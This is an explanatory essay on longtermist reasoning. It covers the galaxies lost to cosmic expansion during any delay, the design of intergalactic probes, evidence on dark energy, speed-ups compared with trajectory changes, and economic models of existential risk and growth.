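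Another commenter argued that the narrower goal is also more practical, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

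## Galaxies lost to cosmic expansion while we wait

Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. This estimate depends on how long galaxies last, and he applied it to a single supercluster. A civilisation that could travel farther would also lose galaxies by waiting, because the expansion of space keeps carrying them permanently out of reach.

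Astronomers have thought since the 1920s that space is expanding, and they long expected gravity to slow the expansion. In 1998 two teams found that it is speeding up instead. Theorists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, a poorly understood property of empty space. In the standard model of cosmology, dark energy makes up about 68 percent of the universe's matter and energy (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

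The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for anything leaving Earth today to reach. If the expansion were slowing down, a traveller with enough time could reach any galaxy.

### The affectable universe

Cosmologists describe the expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t divided by its size today. In the standard model, where dark energy has a constant density, the scale factor will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and galaxy clusters together, so they don't expand. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies, and everything outside that group is moving away.

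Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by a(t). It works like a grid that stretches with space, so distant galaxies keep roughly fixed positions on it while light seems to slow down. Light always crosses one light-year of ordinary space in a year. Once space has doubled in size, that is only half a light-year on the grid, and once space is ten times larger it is a tenth. The total distance on the grid that light can cover if it leaves now, at time t₀, and travels for ever is

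R = c × ∫ dt / a(t), from t₀ to infinity,

where c is the speed of light.

The total is finite if a(t) grows fast enough. Suppose a(t) were already doubling every 12 billion years. Light would then cover half as much of the grid in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 2, the total would approach twice the distance covered in the first period, or about 17.3 billion light-years. The true figure is slightly lower because space is now expanding a little faster than its eventual rate.

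The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts R at 16.5 billion light-years in *The Edges of Our Universe* and calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022) gets 16.6 billion in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, using slightly different measurements.

The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, because the light we see left its galaxies when they were closer together. Less than 5 percent of its galaxies are still within reach. But some galaxies that recede faster than light are reachable, which Ord says even textbooks get wrong. Galaxies recede faster than light beyond 14.4 billion light-years, but the expansion of space behind a light ray also carries the ray forward, so it can reach galaxies somewhat beyond that distance.

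Ord reached the figure of 20 billion galaxies by multiplying the volume of the affectable universe by a recent estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. This gave about 17.5 billion, which he rounded up because astronomers may have missed many small, faint galaxies.

### One part in five billion a year

A traveller who leaves a year late misses the first year of the integral. Since a(t) is 1 today, that year is worth one light-year on the grid, and the affectable radius shrinks by that much. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

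3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this annual loss to one part in five billion. With nearly 20 billion galaxies in the sphere, that is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. The yearly figure is an average, because all the galaxies in a group or cluster cross the boundary at about the same time.

The galaxies that a year's delay puts out of reach are the ones that travellers would have reached last. Light leaving today would take roughly 400 billion years to reach a galaxy one light-year inside the boundary. Such a galaxy would still have value when travellers arrived, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. At the speed of light, travellers could reach half of the galaxies now within reach in 30 billion years and 99 percent in 100 billion.

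Ord calculated how the losses grow with longer delays:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

Ord estimates that after 150 billion years, only the Local Group will remain within reach. By then the affectable radius will have shrunk to about 6 million light-years on the comoving grid, roughly the distance to NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the group. Further delay would lose no more galaxies, because gravity keeps those in the Local Group within reach. Ord cites two 2003 papers that also estimated when this isolation begins. Nagamine and Loeb put it at roughly 100 billion years, and Busha and colleagues at 175 billion. Ord's figure uses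 newer measurements of dark energy.

### What a percentage point of safety is worth

If value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, the break-even formula implies that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth losing at least 1 percent of them, or a delay of about 50 million years. This is five times Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, but the two estimates measure different losses, and a civilisation could suffer both. If a year's delay loses a billionth of the total, as Bostrom assumes, adding the loss from expansion lowers his break-even delay to about 8.5 million years. If settlers could use stored fuel so well that the starlight lost during the delay hardly mattered, expansion would cause most of the loss and 50 million years would be the better estimate.

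In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) also rejects a desperate rush into space, because "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". He argues in the later paper that delay would still be worth it if each year of it improved the chance of success, the speed of the spacecraft or the quality of what settlers did in each galaxy by one part in five billion. For speed, an improvement of one part in 16.5 billion is enough, because the number of galaxies within reach rises with the cube of speed.

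Although the relative loss is small, a year's delay that improved nothing would still give up three galaxies, which anyone who thinks value is linear in resources should regard as an enormous waste. But as with wasted starlight, exposure to other dangers could easily matter more. An extra extinction risk of one in a million per year would cause an expected loss about 5,000 times as large as the loss of those galaxies.

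### Slower spacecraft

No spacecraft will travel at the speed of light. A craft that keeps a constant fraction f of that speed travels f times as far as light would, so the volume it can reach is proportional to f cubed. At 10 percent of light speed, it can reach only a thousandth of the affectable universe, or about 20 million galaxies.

The proportional loss from delay hardly depends on the craft's speed. For a craft travelling at a fraction f of light speed, the reachable radius is f × 16.5 billion light-years and shrinks by f light-years a year, so f cancels when the loss is expressed as a proportion. Ord finds that his table holds roughly for any speed between 2 and 100 percent of light speed, except that isolation comes earlier for slow craft, after about 80 billion years at 2 percent. Below that speed, the exact positions of nearby galaxies start to matter. Below about 0.2 percent,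 a craft launched from Earth's position couldn't escape the Milky Way, so cosmic expansion would hardly matter to its owners.

It is therefore worth waiting to build faster craft. Raising a craft's speed from 50 to 51 percent of light speed would increase the reachable volume by about 6 percent, enough to make up for more than 300 million years of delay.

Expansion slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. To maintain a constant speed, travellers could fire their engines again along the way or split the journey into many shorter trips. A craft that only coasts may get half as far.

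High speed also makes contact with home harder. A colony can signal the home galaxy only if the colonists arrive before cosmic expansion puts home beyond the reach of their messages. Olson calculates that if settlement spreads at more than about 26 percent of light speed, most of the settled volume will never be able to send a signal back. Near the speed of light, the share that cannot approaches seven-eighths. Those colonies would be worthless to someone who cared only about benefits to the home galaxy. Olson compares them to distant descendants, whom people never meet but may still care about for their own sake.

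Bostrom's argument depends on that second attitude for most of the galaxies it counts. The trade-off between delay and safety is the same without it, because the region from which signals can reach home shrinks in the same proportion as the affectable universe. Either way, a percentage point of safety is worth about 50 million years of delay.

### A design for reaching other galaxies

These losses matter only if intergalactic travel is feasible. In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show that it is. They wanted to know why no aliens had already reached the Milky Way, and used humanity as their test case. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

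Their project begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into mirrors and generators, which beam back energy for more mining. Each batch takes five years to process, but growth is exponential, so the machines finish dismantling Mercury in about 31 years. The resulting Dyson swarm captures about a third of the Sun's output.

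The swarm powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this mass by comparison with living things, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their cautious upper limit of 500 tons comes from a 1980 design for a self-copying probe.

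Braking is the hardest part, because each probe has to carry the fuel for it. The required mass rises exponentially with the speed the probe must lose, so Armstrong and Sandberg matched each type of rocket with a speed it could brake from. The last column below shows how long the whole swarm would take to launch all the probes, including spares.

| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
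| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

The version without a rocket relies on cosmic expansion to slow the probe, so it suits only the most distant targets. With the 500-ton replicator, launch times rise to between about 750 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with 50 million years.

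The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light-years, roughly half as far as a craft that holds its speed. Comparing the rows also shows that waiting for faster rockets can gain far more galaxies than it loses. A civilisation that spent a million years moving from fission to fusion rockets would multiply the galaxies within its reach by more than six, and the delay would lose about 0.02 percent of them.

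Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. They assumed that a fission rocket could achieve 90 percent of its theoretical efficiency, while current reactor designs could reach a little over half. At 50 percent, each fission probe would need a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 35, according to their rocket equation. Even at that mass, the launch would take only about two days.

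Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of that density implies about 31 probes for each of the farthest galaxies, and they allowed for 40. With ten times as much dust, the number rises to about 700 trillion. By their formula, this is a problem only for the most distant targets, though they warn that it would make travel outside the Local Group problematic. Even with that much dust, a galaxy a tenth as far away would still need about 31 probes, and lower speeds would greatly reduce the number needed.

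Nobody has built anything like these machines, and the calculation mainly shows that known physics doesn't forbid them. If they are possible, building and launching them would take very little time on the scale of cosmic expansion, so the departure date would depend almost entirely on when humanity acquires the technology and decides to use it.

### If dark energy is weakening

The figure of one part in five billion assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density for ever. Cosmologists test this by measuring w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has a w of exactly −1. Ord explains what other values would mean if they lasted:

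- If w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating, though less sharply, and only a finite number of galaxies is ever within reach.
- If w is above −1/3, the expansion slows and the limit disappears. Travellers could eventually reach a galaxy at any distance.
- If w is below −1, the expansion tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms at a definite date, known as the Big Rip.

The strongest hint of a changing w comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and DESI's researchers use that distance as a ruler to trace how fast space has expanded. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) combined measurements of 14 million galaxies and quasars with data from the afterglow of the Big Bang.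 Weakening dark energy fit the combined data better than constant dark energy, at a significance of 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

The evidence that dark energy is changing weakened somewhat in the following year. In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) report that improved calibration of the supernovae reduced the highest figure from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. They put the odds at about five to one in favour of changing dark energy, but wouldn't bet heavily on it. In June 2026, *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) added information about how galaxies cluster in threes. DESI's data alone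 were then consistent with constant dark energy, although the full combination of data still gave 3.1 sigma evidence for change. In November, *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (Kolonia, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed for the possibility that the published error bars might be too small, which only reduced the result from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma.

Cosmologists disagree about whether dark energy is changing. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she is very convinced that it is, while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. One argument for change is that constant dark energy implies that the three kinds of neutrino together weigh less than laboratory experiments allow. An argument against it is that the average value of w is very close to −1, which would be an odd coincidence if w were changing. The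 best fit also requires w to have been below −1 in the past, which the simplest physical theories don't permit.

In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul separately claimed that the expansion isn't accelerating at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls the claim a false alarm.

If the DESI fit is right and continues into the future, the limit on travel disappears. Lahav and Shah describe a typical version in which w is −0.75 today and rising. In about 6 billion years, matter dominates again, and the expansion rate declines towards zero without ever reversing. With their numbers, light leaving Earth now would pass the present limit of 16.5 billion light-years after roughly 30 billion years and keep going. Delay would make every arrival later but would not put any galaxy out of reach. The only losses from waiting would be those within galaxies, such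 as stars burning their fuel.

However, that forecast goes far beyond the data. The fit describes the past, using a simple formula in which w changes linearly as space grows. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) points out that extending the formula makes w rise to large positive values, which is strange behaviour for dark energy. Other models match the same observations without this rise. If w rose for a while and then settled below −1/3, dark energy would have weakened but the limit on travel would remain.

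This uncertainty mostly favours patience. Either the usual loss rate is about right, or the true rate is below one part in five billion a year and possibly zero. The exceptions are futures with a fixed end date, such as a Big Rip or a Big Crunch, in which the universe stops expanding and collapses. Schilling mentions the Big Crunch as a remote possibility. In these futures, starting later would leave less time. But if the end were 50 billion years away, a year's delay would lose only a few parts in 50 billion.

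## Speed-ups compared with trajectory changes and risk reduction

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed broadening the aim of Bostrom's argument beyond reducing existential risk. If most value lies in the far future, anything that lastingly changes how good that future is could matter enormously. Preventing extinction does this, but better political institutions or moral norms might too.

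Beckstead called such effects trajectory changes and distinguished them from speeding up development. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the main long-run effect of his work was a speed-up. The drafters of the US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and because the Constitution is hard to amend, their choices still affect American government. Beckstead counted the Constitution and the rise of Christianity as trajectory changes. He thought the loss of a much-loved species of dolphin would be a small trajectory change and an existential catastrophe an extreme one.

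Even a tiny trajectory change can outweigh a large speed-up. If settlement would last a billion years, making all of it one millionth better is worth as much as starting a thousand years earlier. Beckstead agreed that extinction would be far worse than missing such an improvement. But the best use of effort also depends on how much difference the effort would make and how many people are already working on the problem. He thought these factors favoured broad work, such as improving education, science and politics, because nobody can predict most small trajectory changes.

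Bostrom replied that weakening a principle always makes it safer, until it amounts to "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". That seems a little unfair, since Beckstead's version still rules out treating survival as the only thing that matters. But it gives much less guidance. Nobody knows which school reform, for example, would improve life a million years from now, whereas people trying to prevent extinction at least know what success would look like.

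### Christiano's doubts about general progress

In *How useful is "Progress"?*, Christiano (2013) argued that progress changes how quickly people reach a destination but not which destination. In a later essay, he added that growth must level off long before the end of human history. He cited economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 percent of its present rate for 1 percent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as modern society.

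Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. The head start would not necessarily have made anyone safer. People create most of the dangers that could permanently change their future, so faster progress makes both the dangers and the means of dealing with them arrive sooner. He concluded that the balance between different kinds of intellectual progress matters about ten times as much as the overall rate. He still thought that most people underestimate how much growth would help the next few generations.

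His argument leaves out the value of reaching a plateau sooner. If growth levels off and humanity's end date stays the same, arriving a century earlier adds a century at the plateau, which could be extremely valuable if humanity has settled a supercluster by then.

### The future as an area under a curve

Ord worked out what those extra years are worth in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value humanity produces per year, v(t), from now until its end T years later. The total value of the future is the area under the curve,

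V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to T,

which equals the average value per year, v̄, times T. This requires value to be something one can add up across time, so it excludes theories that rank futures by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Ord doesn't discount later years.

He then asks how simple changes to the curve affect its area. He calls moving the whole curve earlier an "advancement" and uses "speed-up" only for a permanently faster pace. Both are speed-ups in the broader sense used here, because the same history happens sooner.

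Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year for the next century and 100 units a year after that. The table applies Ord's formulas to futures of 1,000 and one million years. In the formulas, v₀ is the value per year now and v_T is the value per year at the end. The row for a longer future is not in Ord's list.

| Change | Effect on total value | 1,000-year future | Million-year future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
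| Everything happens 10 years earlier, same end date | (v_T − v₀) × 10 | +990 | +990 |
| Everything happens 10 years earlier, including the end | −v₀ × 10 | −10 | −10 |
| History runs 1% faster, same end date | (v_T − v̄) × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | +98 | +98 |
| History runs 1% faster, including the end | −v̄ × (1 − 1/1.01) × T | −892 | about −990,000 |
| Every year is better by 1 unit | 1 × T | +1,000 | +1,000,000 |
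| Every year is better by 1% | 0.01 × v̄ × T | +901 | about +1,000,000 |
| Humanity lasts 10 years longer | v_T × 10 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| The chance of surviving near-term risks rises by 1% of itself (say, from 80% to 80.8%) | 0.01 × v̄ × T | +901 | about +1,000,000 |

Moving history forward by ten years is worth 990 units however long the future lasts, while improving every year or raising the chance of survival is worth about a thousand times more in the longer future than in the shorter one. Running history 1 percent faster does little good in this example because humanity reaches its plateau after a century and conditions stop improving.

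Ord calculates that if the future lasts a million years and its value stays at a high plateau for most of that time, advancing progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since advancing all of progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

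Speed-ups compare better with trajectory changes and risk reduction if value keeps growing over time. If value grew by 2 percent a year until the very end, being a year ahead would make every later year 2 percent better, so an advancement would act like a trajectory change. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long, and suggests that as settlers spread through space, value might grow in proportion to the cube of time. The final year would then be worth four times the average year. For a billion-year future, this would cut Bostrom's break-even delay from ten million years per percentage point of risk to about 2.5 million, which is still very long.

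Many apparent trajectory changes would turn out to be speed-ups, because someone else would have made the same improvement later. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, which makes it a better candidate for a lasting change. Extinction is clearly a lasting change, since nobody would be left to reverse it.

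### Progress that brings the end closer

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord drew attention to the difference between the table's first two rows. Economists often argue that because life is improving, a burst of progress that puts everything a year ahead will make nearly every later year better. Ord showed that whether this is true depends on what eventually ends humanity.

The curve has three parts: the first year, the middle (from then until the end date), and the extra year that would follow if humanity lasted longer. Without the burst, people get the first year and the middle. With the burst and a fixed end date, they get the middle and the extra year, so they trade a year at today's level for one at the final level. If the burst also brings the end forward by a year, they get only the middle. Ord compares this last case to skipping a good early track on an album that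 keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

The death of the Sun or an asteroid impact would probably come on the same date whatever people did, but faster progress might bring forward a nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or the discovery of an irresistibly destructive weapon. Ord argues that historians can show that progress has improved people's lives without ruling out that it has also shortened humanity's future. He doesn't claim that progress is bad or say which kind of ending is more likely.

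He thinks economists missed the problem because their models often have no end date. In such a model, there is always more of the curve to bring forward, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. Discounting also hides the problem, because it makes losses in the distant future count for almost nothing.

Ord also suggests that a chance of humanity's end date being fixed could rescue the case for progress. If that chance is q, advancing progress by a year has an expected value of q × v_T − v₀. If final years (v_T) are ten times as good as present ones (v₀), the advancement is worthwhile when q is above 10 percent. Bostrom's smaller estimate for a settled supercluster was 10²³ people, more than ten trillion times the present population. If value is proportional to population, the required chance that humanity gets that far and then lasts until a fixed date is less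 than one in ten trillion.

Ord's objection is therefore a bigger problem for someone who defends progress by pointing to living standards than for someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers. But defending progress with those numbers requires multiplying a possibly tiny probability by an enormous value, which many people distrust. It also doesn't make speed as important as safety.

When Ord posted the essay on the EA Forum, one reader replied that factory farming might cause more harm than all the good in human lives. If so, and if progress will eventually end factory farming, skipping a year of the present would raise the total, because v₀ in the formula is negative. Ord accepted that this could be correct, but noted that it is very different from the usual case for progress.

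Another reader objected that without growth, institutions may decay and people may become more vulnerable to wars and natural disasters. Ord had anticipated a version of this argument, in which the world is most stable when its economy grows by 3 to 5 percent a year. That would be a reason to raise growth from 2 percent, but perhaps not from 5 percent. He also said that his result doesn't affect the claim that progress is better than stasis.

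A third reader tested whether the result depends on history following a predictable curve. Assume that the risk of extinction depends only on how advanced humanity is. Let W be the expected value of the years needed to reach a more advanced level, P the chance of reaching it, and V₁ the expected value of the future from there. The future is now worth W + P × V₁, so jumping straight to the more advanced level is an improvement if

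(1 − P) × V₁ > W.

If humanity is certain to reach that level anyway, the jump only loses W, as Ord found. But suppose the jump skips a year with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and the future beyond it is worth a billion such years. The jump then has an expected gain of a thousand years' worth of value and loses one. Ord noted the same possibility in his chapter. Real progress can't skip years, though, so people who move faster may only meet the same dangers sooner. Economists have built growth models to study whether faster progress is more likely to avoid dangers or to bring them forward.

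Faster progress could also help humanity survive external threats, even if none would end history on a known date. A commenter on Christiano's later essay suggested that humanity might face an asteroid or aliens, and that its chances would depend on how advanced it was by then. Christiano put the combined probability below 0.01 percent a year. The commenter replied that this could still add up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. That figure is too high for natural disasters, because Ord infers from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 percent over a thousand years.

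### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill revived Beckstead's wider aim in a 2025 series of essays called "Better Futures". In the opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value = S × F.

S, or Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F, so the future has an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible one.

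Eliminating the risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8 to 10 percent of the best possible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it from 8 to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large. Raising F, the value of the future if we survive, from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as making survival certain.

The ratio of 36 depends heavily on the inputs. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 9,801 across the estimates of S and F that MacAskill and Philip Trammell consider reasonable. Their own estimate is about 100. If F were 90 percent instead of 10 and S stayed at 80, the ratio would be 0.44, and the risk to survival would be the larger problem. An F as low as 10 percent is much easier to defend if value is close to linear in resources.

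The ratio also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. With S at 80 percent and F at 10, adding one percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S, but it might be far more than eight times as hard. A company or a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while fair rules for dividing up space would probably require many governments to agree. MacAskill calls the possibility that F is much harder to raise the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

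MacAskill and Trammell give a less obvious reason to discount work on survival. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The average F is 10 percent. But if people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, their world is 95 percent likely to be the badly run one, and the expected F falls to 1.9 percent. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what the average F suggests. The numbers are invented, but it seems plausible that worlds that need rescuing are often in poor shape.

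The *Better Futures* essays assume that F is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader objected that future people may differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replied that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill did not think them negligible. Even if F were negative, raising it would still do good.

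If MacAskill is right about the size of F, delay could be worthwhile even if it did not make survival more likely. On Bostrom's billion-year timescale, raising F from 10 percent to 10.0000001 percent would make up for ten years of delay, if the improvement lasted.

### Whether trajectory changes wash out

The usual objection to trajectory changes is that they wouldn't last. Over millions of years, later events may erase the effects of almost anything people do now, while extinction is permanent. One commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that the Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, and doubted that the world would be noticeably worse for it a thousand years later. If nearly all changes fade, Bostrom's focus on survival is right.

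In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill questions whether extinction is a special case. He thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. In either case, preventing human extinction would mostly change who settles space. If the replacements would do equally well, he suggests, preventing extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears. Caring about who settles space requires believing that some civilisations will predictably be better than others. An AI takeover raises the same issue, since the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation.

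MacAskill's main reply is that history's past instability doesn't prove that it will always be unstable. A roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors disagreed with them, rivals defeated them or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of these obstacles. A government might have AI systems enforce a constitution, keep copies of the original system in several places, and use them to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first could hold it for as long as they liked.

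Permanent control could come in stages. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's expected value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

These mechanisms make lasting change plausible, but they don't show that anyone can steer it. MacAskill requires that an effect be contingent, extremely persistent and predictably good or bad, and his examples support persistence much better than predictability. A constitution that lasted for a billion years would also preserve any mistakes in it. It seems reasonable to predict that a world controlled by one cruel dictator would be worse than one where many people share power, but it is much harder to say which detailed system for allocating galaxies would be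 best. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* similarly judges that many of his practical proposals may have no effect, but that on average they should help if this century does settle much of the future.

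## Whether faster technology raises or lowers total risk

Bostrom's estimate that a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of ten million years holds only if the delay itself adds no risk. Slower technological progress would leave people exposed to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses for longer, but faster progress would give them less time to prepare for dangers nobody has faced before. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether safety comes from technology and wealth or from having more time.

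### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are an example, since the longer the world goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that a large one will hit. Nuclear arsenals are another, because each year brings a further chance of war or accident.

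Step risk, which Ord calls transition risk, comes from making a particular change, however long the change takes. Bostrom's main example was the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He compared a step risk to a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

One technology can both reduce state risk, which is a reason to hurry, and carry step risk, which is a reason to prepare. A superintelligent system might permanently protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, but switching it on could kill them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, Bostrom thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of building it. He therefore considered faster progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

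Nick Bostrom cared more about the order in which technologies arrive than about their overall speed. His principle of differential technological development is to hold back dangerous technologies and bring forward protective ones. For example, he preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could handle the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Suppose the arrival of each carries a one-time 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10 percent. In the opposite order, humanity has to survive both transitions, and the total risk is 19 percent.

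It is unclear how much control anyone has over the order in which technologies are developed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes an argument that prohibiting technology is contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. But it suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, even a few years of favouring protective technologies might be quite valuable.

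### Moving through dangerous stages faster

It is harder to say how total risk changes if all technology speeds up together. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, began the project alone in 2019. The full derivation below follows their December 2024 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

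They start with the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The probability that humanity survives for ever is

S = exp(−∫ δ dt), from now to infinity.

The integral is the cumulative risk. A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for a century adds 0.1 to it, which on its own would leave a 90.5 percent chance of survival. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the integral finite.

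Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Today's level carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the next level 0.3 percent, and the one after that is safe. If each dangerous level lasts a century, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is 67 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each level lasts 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2, and the chance of survival rises to 82 percent.

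The faster history would probably look more reckless to the people in it, because its risk of catastrophe in the first century is 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent in the slower one. But by the end of that century the faster world is safe, while the slower world has yet to go through its most dangerous century.

If no safe level exists and cumulative risk is infinite, the chance of survival is zero, and a temporary burst of progress can't change it. The burst may still bring the catastrophe forward and so shorten history, a possibility Ord raised. A permanent acceleration can sometimes raise the chance of survival above zero. For instance, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, cumulative risk is infinite when technology grows in proportion to time, but finite when it grows in proportion to time squared.

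Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because any constant hazard eventually destroys civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower, but humanity would again have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards of the past century.

### Becoming rich enough to pay for safety

The model so far gives no reason to expect a safer level ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see reason to hope for one, even if technology has raised the hazard rate up to now, because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety.

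They measure technology, A, by the most that the world could consume. Society actually consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by banning risky methods of production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if the share stays the same, while halving the share cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would halve its hazard rate.

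A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety in each period to maximise expected welfare, discounting the future by 2 percent a year. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they could lose is less valuable, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and there is more to protect, so the planner starts giving up consumption and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described pollution the same way.

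The simulation starts in 1949 and sets the present hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The rate keeps rising for roughly another 25 years, peaks at just under 0.2 percent, and eventually falls by about 0.4 percent of its value each year. This gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead today would skip ten years of risk and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

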